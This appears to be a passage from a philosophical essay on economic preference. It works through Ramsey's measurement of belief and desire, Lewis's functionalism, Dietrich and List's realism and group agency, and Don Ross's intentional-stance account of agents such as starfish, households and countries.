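Decision theory can take the place of the detective's story. A miniature version could describe Erna, the dinner guest from the fruit-basket example. Dark clouds strengthen her belief that it will rain, her preferences rank the prizes in a bet, and her beliefs and preferences together lead her to take the bet that is best on average. The Ramsey sentence is then that Erna has two states such that dark clouds change the first, the second ranks prizes, and the two together lead her to take the bet that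 is best on average. "Belief" names the first state and "preference" the second. We don't need to define either one first, just as we can solve two equations for two unknowns together.

Lewis (1974) argues in *Radical Interpretation* that decision theory, in its basic form, only organises what everybody already accepts about belief, desire and choice. This is his reply to the objection that it may seem odd to define everyday words by a mathematical theory.

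Lewis identifies a preference with the state that fills the role, which in people is presumably a brain state. He allows that this state may differ between species, or even between two people, so "preference" works like "the mayor", which picks out a different person in each town. Other functionalists identify the preference with the property of having *some* state that fills the role, a property Erna could share with a hiring committee. This second version suits economists who compare different kinds of chooser, but both versions ascribe preferences to the same choosers.

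A theory of real people will seldom fit them exactly. Lewis considers a detective whose story gets one time wrong, so that strictly it is true of nobody. The names in the story should still refer to the three people who come closest to fitting it, provided they come close enough. But if two trios fit equally well, Lewis is inclined to say that the names refer to nobody. This could be a problem for functionalists about preference, because more than one combination of beliefs and preferences might fit everything a person does.

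### A trip, a concert and a dinner

Ramsey described his measurement procedure in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. Suppose an economist wants to know how much Erna values a trip, a concert and a dinner, and how likely she thinks rain is. If Erna turns down a bet that wins her the trip if it rains, she may doubt that it will rain or may not care much for the trip. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls this "the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire".

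Ramsey's solution starts with something whose truth does not matter to the bettor in itself, which he called an ethically neutral proposition. A coin toss will usually do. The economist offers Erna two bets. One pays the trip on heads and nothing on tails, and the other pays nothing on heads and the trip on tails. Erna would rather have the trip than nothing, but she doesn't mind which bet she gets. Let h be the strength of her belief in heads, and T and N the values she puts on the trip and on nothing. If she values a bet by weighting each prize by how likely she thinks it is (its expected utility), her indifference means that

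hT + (1 − h)N = hN + (1 − h)T

which simplifies to

(2h − 1)(T − N) = 0

Since Erna prefers the trip, T and N differ, so h must be 0.5. This derivation fixes her degree of belief before anyone knows how much she wants the trip, which is how Ramsey avoids the circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the same derivation in more formal notation.

The economist can now use the coin to measure values. She assigns 1 to the trip and 0 to getting nothing, a choice as arbitrary as the fixed points of a thermometer, and looks for other pairs of options between which Erna is indifferent.

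| Erna is indifferent between | and | so |
|---|---|---|
| the concert | the trip on heads, nothing on tails | the concert is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| the dinner | the concert on heads, nothing on tails | the dinner is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| the dinner | the trip if it rains, otherwise nothing | her belief in rain is 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.25 |

These numbers lead to predictions that could be false. A bet that pays the concert if it rains should be worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to Erna, and a bet that pays the dinner on heads should be worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. She should therefore be indifferent between them, although nobody has yet asked her about either. If she clearly prefers one, she does not choose by expected utility with these beliefs and values. The Ramsey sentence for Erna is therefore an empirical claim, even though the same theory defines both "belief" and "preference".

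The last row of the table assumes that Erna would enjoy the trip as much in the rain as in the dry. If a wet trip is worth only 0.8 to her, her degree of belief in rain must be 0.25 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.31, so the economist has underestimated it. Ramsey addresses this by describing the prizes fully enough to include the weather. Philosophers have also questioned ethical neutrality, since somebody might care about almost anything, even how a coin lands.

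### What a representation theorem leaves open

Ramsey's procedure measures a person's beliefs one at a time, while a representation theorem covers them all at once. The theorem states conditions on her preferences among bets, such as transitivity. If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function for which she always prefers the bet with the higher expected utility. Many such theorems also state that the probability function is unique, and that the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

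Erna's choices don't depend on where we set the zero and unit of her utility scale. If we multiply all her utilities by ten and add twenty, the trip is worth 30, the concert 25, the dinner 22.5 and nothing 20. Her belief in rain, r, must then satisfy 22.5 = 30r + 20(1 − r), which gives 0.25 again. The concert was worth twice as much as the dinner on the first scale but not on the second, so that comparison has no meaning. The concert is halfway between nothing and the trip on both scales. Dietrich and List see no harm in leaving the scale open, unless someone wants to use utilities to compare how well off different people are.

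In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda described a rival that the theorems do not exclude, because they establish that the probability function is unique only on the assumption that the person goes by expected utility. Suppose instead that Erna's beliefs run from 1 to 10, and that each equals nine times the old probability plus one. Her belief in rain is now 3.25 and her belief in no rain is 7.75. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so they don't behave like probabilities even on a scale of ten. Suppose too that she values a bet by subtracting 1 from each belief and dividing by 9 before multiplying by the utilities. The bet on a trip in the rain is then worth (3.25 − 1) ÷ 9 × 1 = 0.25, as before, and every other bet also keeps its old value.

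Functionalists have a good reply to Zynda. The odd rule exactly undoes the odd scale, so the state labelled 3.25 does just what the state labelled 0.25 did. It is one state with two labels, like a temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Still, the case shows that Erna's choices alone do not prove that her beliefs obey the laws of probability.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* discusses rival accounts of a person's state of mind that differ in more than their labels. The rivalry arises in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis used. In it, people rank propositions rather than bets, and we can think of these propositions as pieces of news. Suppose Erna could be promoted, stay in her current position or be dismissed, and that we have two accounts of her state of mind.

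| | Promotion | No change | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, first account | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Utility, first account | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Belief, second account | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Utility, second account | 0.67 | 0 | −2 |

Multiplying belief by utility gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3 on both accounts, allowing for rounding. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain, preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only these products, so both accounts produce the same ranking of all possible news. For example, "promotion or no change" has a utility of 0.43 on the first account and 0.35 on the second, and both rank it between promotion and no change. But there is a real difference in what Erna believes, since she thinks no change is more likely than promotion on the first account and less likely on the second.

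An economist could try to tell the accounts apart by Ramsey's method, offering Erna the same prize on different events. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that existing theorems avoid Jeffrey's problem only by imposing conditions too strict for ordinary people to satisfy, or by relying on information that an interpreter could not have without already understanding the agent. The philosopher Donald Davidson rejected Ramsey's method for the second reason, because it describes the bets in a language that the bettor must understand. This objection matters little with Erna, who can tell the economist that she has understood the offer, but it would matter for a chooser without language.

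Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg made a more general objection in 2011. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report it, a representation theorem proves only that we *can represent* Erna as having certain beliefs and desires, not that she has them. This seems right, and functionalists need not disagree. They take the mathematics from the theorem and rely on their definition to link it to real states. But the definition also includes what causes those states, so a good fit with Erna's choices is not enough to show that she has them.

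### Charity and naturalness

Lewis's own answer to rival interpretations is that more than choices constrains an interpretation. In *Radical Interpretation* he imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour, as decision theory describes. Another is charity, which in its refined form means ascribing to Karl roughly the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, and roughly the desires our basic values would give us if we had his beliefs. Lewis allows for differences in upbringing. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

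The principle of charity can settle Erna's case. Suppose she knows that of twenty colleagues in her position, nine won promotion, eight saw no change and three lost their jobs. Most of us would then have a degree of belief of about 0.45 in promotion and about 0.15 in dismissal. These are the beliefs in the second account, so an interpreter should choose that one.

In another 1983 paper, *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis added that an interpretation should use natural categories where it can. For example, we should take someone to want a long life, rather than to want a long life if he was born on any day but Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was born on a Monday. For anyone not born on a Monday, the two desires would lead to much the same behaviour. Naturalness also counts against Zynda's rule, if we regard it as a real rival.

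These constraints work less well as a complete theory. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that to apply charity, an interpreter must already know what Karl takes his evidence to be and what he expected before he had it, which are both facts about his mind. Lewis could reply that the interpreter may try out whole sets of beliefs and desires and keep the one that best satisfies all the principles, a method he explicitly allows. This explains where the interpreter can start, but several sets might still satisfy the principles equally well. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek pointed out in 2007 that charitable interpreters with different values and evidence would interpret the same person differently.

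Eriksson and Hájek also imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but has ordinary beliefs. For the monk, T equals N in Ramsey's equation, so (2h − 1)(T − N) is zero whatever h is. His choices therefore fit every possible set of beliefs. The principle of charity helps us work out what he believes, since he has seen much the same world as we have and has presumably drawn similar conclusions. But his beliefs never affect which bet he takes, so it is hard to see how they play the role that, on the functionalist account, makes them beliefs.

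One reply is to look at what such states do in other people. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) concedes that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and he brings in others of Karl's kind. If dark clouds put the monk into a state that leads most people to carry umbrellas, that state can count as a belief that it will rain, even though the monk does not mind getting wet. The monk is therefore a counterexample to defining belief by betting alone, but not to functionalism.

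Lewis's constraints are most useful for choosers who resemble us. We have a fair idea of what we would want in Erna's place, but much less idea of what we would want in the place of a hiring committee or a booking program. A unique program also has no others of its kind to compare it with. Naturalness might still favour simple rankings over contrived ones. But a functionalist who relies on charity should expect preferences to be less determinate in unfamiliar choosers, even if those choosers are as consistent as Erna.

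Lewis accepts some indeterminacy in people too. If no interpretation fits perfectly, several may be equally good compromises. His example is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. This is more lenient than his verdict on the detective's story, where the names referred to nothing because two trios fit equally well. The lenient view seems better suited to economics, since it would be odd to deny that Erna has a belief about rain just because 0.24 and 0.26 both fit her slightly erratic choices.

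But Lewis refuses to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He rightly calls this a credo, since it gives no reason to think that the missing constraints exist.

### From the theory to the states

Even if we can settle on an interpretation of Erna, a behaviourist may still regard her beliefs and preferences as only a way of keeping track of her choices. Dietrich and List reply with an argument from scientific practice. They argue that our best theories of economic decisions need relations or functions that play the roles of preferences and beliefs. In a normal science, scientists treat whatever their best theories require as real, at least provisionally, unless there are independent reasons to doubt those theories. Economics is a normal science, so economists should provisionally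 treat preferences and beliefs as real.

Dietrich and List use "require" to mean that something is present in every acceptable model of the theory. Particle physics required the Higgs boson in this sense before anyone had detected it. Erna's utility of 0.5 for the concert is not required, because some acceptable models assign the concert 25 instead. But all of them share her ranking of the bets and place the concert halfway between nothing and the trip. The argument therefore supports the reality of a structured ranking, but gives no reason to look for a particular utility number in Erna's head.

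The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject a premise. Experiments give some reason to doubt that people maximise expected utility, but Dietrich and List also count psychologically richer theories, which still contain something that plays the preference role. They admit that theories built on simple rules of thumb, with nothing to maximise, are legitimate competitors. If such theories turned out to be better, we would have to check the first premise again. A rule such as "take whatever is nearest the till" might fail that check, but the car buyer's shortcut would probably pass, since it still yields a preference between any two cars, though no utility function.

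A behaviourist could instead reject the premise about normal science and treat the unobservable parts of a theory as useful fictions. Dietrich and List answer that economists would then be more sceptical about preferences than physicists are about electrons, and would need to explain why. This answer is persuasive unless the behaviourist is equally sceptical about electrons.

Dietrich and List also argue that realism about preferences affects research. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes the medium-sized apple when the bowl also holds a larger and a smaller one. When the largest is missing, the guest takes the small apple. The guest may have preferences about apples in particular settings, or may be following a rule of politeness. Both hypotheses fit these two choices. A behaviourist with only these choices as evidence has no reason to ask which hypothesis is true.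 A mentalist would ask the guest, or see what the guest takes when the host leaves the room.

Dietrich and List treat playing the preference role as a sign that something is a mental state. They leave open whether playing that role is enough to make something a mental state, because some mental states may also involve conscious experience.

### Groups and the charge of triviality

List and Philip Pettit take a stronger position in *Group Agency* (2011). They consider groups entirely from the outside, and hold that a group is an agent with beliefs and desires of its own if it forms and acts on states that play the right roles. Their argument draws on a voting problem that can arise when, for example, a firm will build a factory only if demand will rise and the site is safe.

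| | Will demand rise? | Is the site safe? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Director 2 | yes | no | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but a board that took a majority vote on every question would accept both conditions and still refuse to build. To act coherently, it needs a further rule, such as voting only on the two conditions and then drawing the conclusion. Under that rule the firm builds, although two of its three directors think it should not. The firm's view of the project depends on the procedure by which it forms its judgements and acts on them, so we can't find that view by counting its directors' opinions.

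Guala suspects that functionalists win the argument too easily. If "mental" covers anything that plays the preference role, economists have been talking about mental states all along, and their long dispute was a misunderstanding. He doubts that it was, because behavioural economists wanted psychology to have a larger part in the theory of choice and their opponents wanted to keep it out. Guala adds that behavioural economists urged their colleagues to look "under the hood", whereas classic functionalism's supporters in artificial intelligence hoped to understand the mind without looking there.

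The functionalist claim is not trivial, even though Guala is right about what many economists were arguing over. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and Dietrich and List argue against this. Nor is it trivial to say that a particular chooser has states that play the roles. Erna could have failed the test with the two bets worth 0.125, and a board that votes on every question separately can end up with no coherent view.

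Functionalists can also answer Guala's point that no single science of the mental will explain the preferences of people, crabs and robots. They can agree that each needs its own science of the mechanisms, but say that decision theory unites the cases because it explains choices by preferences whatever the mechanism is. Dietrich and List distinguish the mental from the neural and reject any reduction of preferences to brain processes, so they do not need a common mechanism. Guala would call this shared theory the theory of choice, not a science of the mental. The disagreement then seems to be largely about a word, since he accepts that functionalists share his main premise that preferences are dispositions.

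Lewis's functionalism and Guala's definition may still differ over how a chooser works inside. A machine could have a long list of bets, each paired with the response Erna would give, and so take every bet she would take. Suppose a weather forecast then raises her belief in rain from 0.25 to 0.5. The trip if it rains becomes worth as much to her as the concert, and the concert if it rains becomes worth as much as the dinner. This one change in belief alters both choices and many others. The machine's designer would have to correct the list entry by entry, or write a second list for days with that forecast. With enough lists, the machine could match Erna in all circumstances, and it would then have her dispositions to choose. A functionalist of Lewis's kind can still deny that it has her preferences, because nothing in it plays the role of a belief about rain that combines with a separate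 ranking of prizes. Guala's definition requires only that the machine's causal properties make it respond as Erna would, so he would find it harder to deny that the machine has her preferences.

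## Ross's intentional-stance account, tested on starfish, households and countries

Don Ross bases his account of economic preference on what Dennett calls the intentional stance. An economist who could not open the machine that matches Erna bet for bet would be taking this stance if she predicted its behaviour by asking what somebody with Erna's beliefs and preferences would do. Ross ascribes preferences wherever doing so captures a real pattern in behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it, so the lists inside the machine would not count against ascribing preferences to it.

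Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. In practice, someone playing against it predicts its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then working out its best move. In principle, she could instead trace the current through its circuits or read its program. We predict people in the same way, starting from what someone in their position ought to believe and want. If the prediction fails because the program has a bug or the person is drunk, we have to examine the program or the person's psychology.

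### A pattern in a thousand dinners

A successful prediction could be luck, and people often see patterns in noise. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still shorter than the list once corrections are added.

Suppose an observer records where Tony ate on 1,000 evenings, writing 1 for Vesuvio and 0 for Bella Napoli. The list takes 1,000 binary digits. The observer already knows both restaurants' opening days and prices, and tries the rule that Tony goes to Vesuvio when it is open unless it costs at least five dollars more. Suppose this rule takes 200 digits to state and gets 20 evenings wrong. Ten digits are enough to identify any one of the 1,000 evenings, so correcting the mistakes takes another 200 digits, and the record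 now fits into 400. If Tony had tossed a coin every evening, the rule would have been wrong about 500 times and the corrections alone would have taken about 5,000 digits, so the observer would have done better to keep the original list.

A second observer might use a rule that takes 300 digits and gets only ten evenings wrong, which also comes to 400. The two rules may give different predictions about where Tony will eat tomorrow. Dennett accepts that both patterns are then real and that no further fact about Tony makes one of them the right one. Lewis accepted ties between imperfect interpretations but refused to believe in ties between perfect ones, while Dennett allows both.

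Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so know which finger movements she will make to order 500 shares in General Motors. They would still miss something if they did not see that she could have placed the same order with different movements and that the market would have reacted the same way.

Ross (1995), in *Real Patterns and the Ontological Foundations of Microeconomics*, brought the idea to economics in a dispute with the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg. Rosenberg had argued that economics is more like mathematics than an empirical science, because economists judge one another's work by standards that do not come from discoveries about the world. Ross replied that economics is empirical, but that most philosophers were wrong about what it studies. He developed his account of what it does study in a 2005 book, *Economic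 Theory and Cognitive Science*. Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, still holds that the intentional stance offers the best defence of the methods of mainstream microeconomics. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, interpret belief and preference in the same way in models of how norms change.

### Agents and people

Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, says that economics studies agents, whereas most philosophers had assumed that it studies human behaviour. He defines an agent as "a reference point for ascription of a utility function". A reference point here is just an entry in an index, like the letters *i* and *j* that economists use to track whose utility is whose.

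Economists also give technical meanings to other everyday words. In economic theory, a person's income is the most she could have spent during the year and still been as wealthy at the end as at the beginning. Someone with a salary of $50,000 whose shares rose by $10,000 had an income of $60,000 in this sense, although nobody paid her the extra $10,000. Ross thinks that asking economists to study people instead of agents is as misguided as asking them to study payslips instead of income, though he agrees that they must show what the concept of an agent is useful for.

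Early neoclassical economists such as William Stanley Jevons assumed one agent for each human body, even if the agent was only the part of the person that cared about material comforts. Samuelson hardly needed agents, since he started from the total demand for goods. Economists brought agents back after the Second World War, partly because game theory needs players with different aims and partly because they wanted to know whom a policy would benefit. Ross thinks they were right, since competition requires distinct units, but he thinks nothing in the theory requires those units to be people. In a competitive market, firm *i* maximises *i*'s profits and firm *j* maximises *j*'s, and in the model that may be the only difference between them.

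### A starfish and a crowd of random shoppers

For Ross, an agent must respond consistently when some things become scarcer relative to others. Starfish are "perfectly respectable agents" in this sense, although they have no brains. Natural selection has given their motor systems dispositions that move them towards prey and away from predators in the right surroundings.

Suppose a starfish is feeding on a bed of mussels and leaves when few remain, but leaves sooner if there is another bed nearby. By staying, it gives up food it could be eating elsewhere, which economists call an opportunity cost. Its behaviour responds to this opportunity cost, although nothing inside the animal need represent it. If a utility function for mussels, distance and danger also predicted what the starfish would do when we moved the beds, Ross could attribute preferences to it. He cites no experiment on starfish,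 so this example only illustrates what he would accept.

Guala would probably agree about the starfish, since his test is sensitivity to costs and information. A functionalist like Lewis would also look for one state that represents where the mussels are and another that ranks the outcomes. An animal whose movements depend directly on its surroundings may not have these separate states. Ross does not think the separation matters, and he makes the same point about large firms. A strategy that raises profits may consist of habits spread over many branch offices, even if nobody at the firm calculated that it would raise them.

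A result published by the economist Gary Becker in 1962 goes further, showing that market behaviour can be orderly even when households do not respond sensibly to anything. Suppose each household has $60 and divides it completely at random between pizzas and other things. Households then spend an average of $30 on pizza, which buys three pizzas at $10 each or two at $15. The higher price also makes households poorer, but demand falls even if we compensate them by raising their budget to $75, enough for three pizzas and $30 of other things. Average spending on pizza is then $37.50, which buys two and a half pizzas. Demand therefore falls as the price rises, although no household prefers anything to anything else.

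Ross takes Becker's result to mean that most of consumer theory makes no use of the idea that agents are people. The arithmetic supports him, because a perfectly rational consumer whose utility was the number of pizzas multiplied by the money left for other things would also spend exactly half her budget on pizza. We can therefore describe the whole crowd as one consistent consumer. The record of any single household is random and can't be compressed, so by Dennett's test the crowd shows a real pattern that its members lack.

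But the result also weakens the evidence for preferences in real markets. If random shoppers buy less when the price goes up, a drop in purchases cannot show that shoppers have preferences. Their limited budgets explain most of the drop, just as the beach explained most of the route of Simon's ant. An economist can still ascribe a preference to the crowd, but it is hard to see what this adds to saying that people have limited money.

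### Splitting a household

Households are more typical agents than starfish, since development economists routinely treat them as agents. Suppose Vince and Margie can afford only one of a holiday, a new boiler and piano lessons for their daughter. They have agreed that Vince decides whenever the boiler is an option and that Margie decides otherwise.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
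| Vince | holiday | boiler | lessons |
| Margie | lessons | holiday | boiler |

Vince books the holiday when the alternative is the boiler, and buys the boiler when the alternative is the lessons. When the choice is between the holiday and the lessons, Margie pays for the lessons. An economist with a record of the household's spending would find that its preferences form a cycle, which no utility function fits.

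According to Ross, economists respond to such failures by dividing the agent into several agents. Vince and Margie each have a consistent ranking, and these rankings, together with the rule about the boiler, explain every purchase. Splitting the household also changes predictions about policy. If the government pays a child allowance to Margie instead of Vince, a model with a single consumer predicts no change in spending, because the household's total budget is the same. A model with two agents allows that more of the money may go on piano lessons. Ross notes that treating husbands and wives as one consumer often leads to bad welfare policy.

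This practice seems to favour Ross's opponents. If economists turn to individual people whenever a household or firm stops making sense, people look like the real agents and the household looks like a convenient simplification. Ross calls this the strongest argument against him. He answers that it works only if economists treat models of individuals as more authoritative than equally successful models of other things, and that in practice they do not. Most economists never estimate the utility function of a single person. They also do not always treat the person as the smallest agent, since some explain addiction or procrastination by dividing one person into several agents.

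Guala holds that the hiring committee had a cyclic preference, produced by its voting rule, whereas Ross makes consistency part of being an agent. In *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, Ross (2006) allows limited, local contradictions, but asks how we could have evidence that a system is pursuing goals if its goals contradict one another throughout. The committee might therefore count as an agent when it allocates its travel budget, but not when it ranks Smith, Jones and Brown. Ross would have economists model the members for that choice.

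Ross and Guala describe the same votes differently, and the difference can change what an economist predicts. If the committee first chooses between Smith and Jones and everyone votes sincerely, the job goes to Brown, whom member 1 likes least. Member 1 can do better by voting for Jones in the first round. Jones then beats both Smith and Brown, and member 1 gets a second choice instead of a third. An economist who has only recorded that the committee prefers Smith to Jones will wrongly predict that Smith wins the first vote, while one who has split the committee into agents will look out for member 1's switch to Jones.

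Splitting is less useful with the car buyer. Her concerns for comfort, speed and price cannot vote tactically, so modelling them as three agents who vote on each pair would add nothing to what we can already predict from her shortcut. Guala's description seems better in her case, since it lets us keep one chooser and look to psychology for the cause of the cycle.

### A country that trades

Ross's most ambitious example is a country. Since the work of Jan Tinbergen in 1962, economists have predicted trade with an equation that resembles Newton's law of gravity:

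Mᵢⱼ = α × Yᵢ^β × Yⱼ^γ × Nᵢ^ζ × Nⱼ^υ × Dᵢⱼ^σ × Uᵢⱼ

M is the value of some good that country *i* sends to country *j*. Y stands for a country's income, N for its population and D for the distance between the two countries. U is a random error, and economists estimate the constant α and the exponents from data. If β and γ are 1 and σ is −1, doubling either country's income doubles the trade between them, and doubling the distance halves it.

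The gravity equation compresses a great deal of data, but that alone is not a reason to ascribe preferences to countries. Planets also attract one another according to their size and distance, and we don't ascribe preferences to them. For years, economists used the gravity model simply because it fitted the data. According to Ross, they accepted it as a proper part of trade theory only once they could derive it from the behaviour of rational countries trying to get the best return on their resources. In the derivation he discusses, published by Robert Feenstra and colleagues in 2001, countries gain by specialising in different varieties of a product and selling them to each other.

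Economists call such a derivation a microfoundation. Ross argues that they use it to show that the pattern is an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Philosophers tend to assume that the agents must be individual people, but on his account they can be countries, and economists then don't have to explain each exporter's decisions.

Ross is right that economists often take the country as their unit of analysis. Some models of the business cycle go further and treat an entire economy as one person who lives forever. But trade theory is a less clear example than he suggests, because it is normally firms that develop new varieties and sell them abroad. A trade economist could reasonably say that the firms are the agents and that the country's exports are just the sum of theirs. Ross could reply that the two models are compatible and that economists should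 use whichever predicts better.

Trade policy also gives economists reason to treat a country as several agents. Suppose a government taxes imported steel and then subsidises carmakers because steel has become expensive. It would be hard to explain both measures by one sensible ranking of outcomes. It is easier if steel producers and carmakers each lobby for what they want and politicians need the support of both. Ross describes trade policies as temporary equilibria in games of this kind.

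### Why a person is a poor example of an agent

On Ross's account, an agent's preferences cannot change. If Erna gives up meat, she is still the same person, but the utility function that ranked steak above lentils no longer describes her, so Ross concludes that a new agent has replaced the old one. He draws partly on general equilibrium theory, the mathematical theory of how all the markets in an economy clear together. In that theory, every participant ranks all possible states of the world once and for all. People do not do this, which Ross considers an excellent reason not to identify the participants with people.

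An economist could still treat Erna as one agent by describing the options more finely, so that she has always ranked steak eaten before her conversion above lentils, and steak eaten after it below lentils. But then nothing she did could count as a change in her preferences, and Ross regards such permanent preferences as a fiction for people.

The rule is too strict if taken literally. Suppose the extra price Tony will pay for Vesuvio rises slowly from five dollars to six over the 1,000 evenings. If every small change makes a new agent, the observer needs a new rule for each agent. Five rules of 200 digits would already be as long as the original list, so the pattern would disappear. A single rule with a slowly rising price limit would be much shorter. Dennett's test therefore gives Ross a reason to let an agent survive gradual changes, which Ross's own definition does not allow.

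People also reverse their preferences without any lasting change of mind. Psychologists often describe how people value a delayed reward by the formula

v = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a cigarette at a party is worth 50 to a smoker at the time, while abstaining brings a benefit worth 100 five days later. Let k be 1 per day, which is very impatient but keeps the arithmetic simple. Ten days before the party, the cigarette is worth 50 ÷ 11, or about 4.5, and the benefit of abstaining is worth 100 ÷ 16, or about 6.3. She resolves not to smoke. At the party, the cigarette is worth 50 and the benefit 100 ÷ 6, or about 17, so she smokes. If she had discounted the future by the same percentage for each day of delay, her preference would not have reversed.

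The psychiatrist George Ainslie models such a person as a game between a short-range interest in smoking and a long-range interest in not smoking. An evening in a bar favours the short-range interest, and a habit of jogging favours the long-range one. Ross adopts this approach. Some researchers also model groups of neurons as agents, but Ross denies that each interest must correspond to a part of the brain. An interest may be temporary, such as an interest in scratching an itch while it lasts.

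Other economists keep one agent per person and treat temptation as an outside disturbance to that agent. Ross finds these models useful but thinks the boundary between agent and disturbance is arbitrary. He asks why a person's urge to put too much butter on her toast should count as a disturbance when her longing for a sports car counts as a preference. The example of Erna's politeness raised the same problem about masks. Ross accepts the pragmatic answer that an economist may draw the line wherever it helps her to predict, as long as she does not claim to have discovered where the agent really ends.

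Ross prefers insects as standard examples of agents because an insect does not keep reversing its preferences over its lifetime, so one utility function can describe the whole animal. A person corresponds to any one agent only for a while, and in this respect is more like a country than an insect.

Ross still has to explain why economists can predict people at all, and his answer is that other people make us predictable. Anyone who wants to cooperate needs partners who will behave tomorrow roughly as they did today, so we encourage consistency in one another from childhood on. The rewards and punishments often take very little effort, such as a smile or a frown. Ross adds that institutions do more to keep us consistent. If someone keeps spending more than she earns, her credit rating falls, so her impatience causes her trouble now and not only in old age.

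Ross (2022), in *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*, applies this to minds in general. Following Dennett, he holds that minds are patterns that people build together, not hidden causes of behaviour that others have to guess at. People build these patterns mostly by telling stories about themselves and holding one another to those stories. So when Tony tells his friends that he prefers Vesuvio, he both reports a fact about himself and gives them an expectation that he may find awkward to disappoint. This helps explain why self-reports often predict behaviour even if people have limited access to the causes of their choices.

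If society makes persons in this way, it might also make them from things other than human beings. In an interview during the COVID-19 pandemic, published in *Economics, Metaphysics and Cognition*, Marshall asked Ross about robots. Ross saw no reason in principle why a robot could not become a person, provided that it discovered patterns for itself, could act in the world as well as manipulate symbols, and had a motive to adjust its own states under social pressure. He thought robots at the time met the second condition only crudely and came nowhere near meeting the others. But a program could be an economic agent without being a person, since a starfish meets few of these conditions and is still an economic agent.

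### Are the preferences real?

If economists may divide the world into agents however it suits them, preferences can seem to be only useful fictions, a view philosophers call instrumentalism. Ross sometimes encourages this reading, for instance when he says that economists may count as an agent anything that gives them "predictive leverage" and fits with other established models.

Dennett's test offers a reply, because the observer chooses whether to look for a pattern in Tony's dinners but not whether a short rule will fit them. If Tony had chosen by tossing a coin, she could not have reduced the record to 400 digits, however interested she was in his preferences. Observers with different purposes may prefer different patterns, and two patterns may tie. *Grokking the intentional stance*, a summary of Dennett's view on the forum LessWrong, concludes that no observer-independent fact settles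 whether a system is an agent. That goes too far if it means that any ascription is as good as any other.

Compression alone is not enough, because a short rule might fit 1,000 evenings by coincidence. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), Ross and the philosopher James Ladyman also require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases. A rule for Tony's dinners should still work when Vesuvio changes its prices. This brings Ross close to Guala, since one would expect a disposition to produce a pattern that persists when circumstances change.

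The main remaining difference between Guala and Ross is over causes. For Guala, Tony's preference is a state of Tony. Ross says he is sympathetic to behaviourism as a method, by which he means looking for the causes of variation in behaviour mostly in the environment. The pattern we call Tony's preference may therefore depend on his friends' expectations and on local prices as much as on anything inside him. Ross can still say that preferences cause choices if, like Vredenburgh, he takes causes to be difference-makers. But calling the preference Tony's is less natural if what makes the difference lies largely outside him.

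Ross's account is a weaker realism than Dietrich and List's, but it is not instrumentalism. On his account, a preference is real in roughly the way a traffic jam is. A jam lasts for hours while individual cars enter and leave it, and drivers are right to plan around it, although no part of any car corresponds to it.

### The place of people in economics

Several critics object that Ross leaves out the people economics is supposed to be about. In *Are we witnessing a revolution in methodology of economics?*, Lagueux (2008) responds to Ross's 2005 book by defending two traditional ideas that Ross attacks. One is methodological individualism, the view that economists should explain social outcomes by the actions of individuals. The other is that rationality is fundamental to economics.

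The household example gives individualism some support, since the economist could not explain the household's purchases until she considered Vince and Margie separately. But Becker's random shoppers count against making individualism a general rule, because market demand follows a simple law even though preferences don't explain the shoppers' individual choices. Ross keeps rationality in the thin sense of consistent choice, but he gives up the idea that an agent must reason its way to its choices, which a starfish cannot do.

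The economist John Davis raises a related objection. If economic agents are individual selves, and individual willpower is not the main cause of human behaviour, selves seem to have no effect on the economy. Davis finds that conclusion unacceptable and blames the standard theory of the agent. Ross agrees that selves make a difference, because people who have built stable selves are easier to cooperate with, but he avoids the conclusion by denying that economic agents are selves.

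This reply protects the theory but makes its language easy to misunderstand. Some macroeconomists hold that all unemployment is voluntary. Ross explains that this means markets in competitive equilibrium do not waste workers' skills, and that it implies nothing about how any worker feels. The economists may mean that, but the claim sounds callous towards people who have lost their jobs. A minister who hears that the unemployed prefer not to work will probably take it as a claim about people, and may cut their benefits.

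The objection is most serious when economists give advice. They usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they prefer. But if the policy changes people's preferences, then on Ross's account new agents have replaced the old ones, and we cannot say that any agent became better off. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, propose a statistical version of the stance for judging welfare. In his earlier work, Ross uses a simpler standard, whether people are materially richer. He insists that people matter morally even though they are not the agents of economic theory, and suggests that this is partly because becoming a distinct person takes so much effort.

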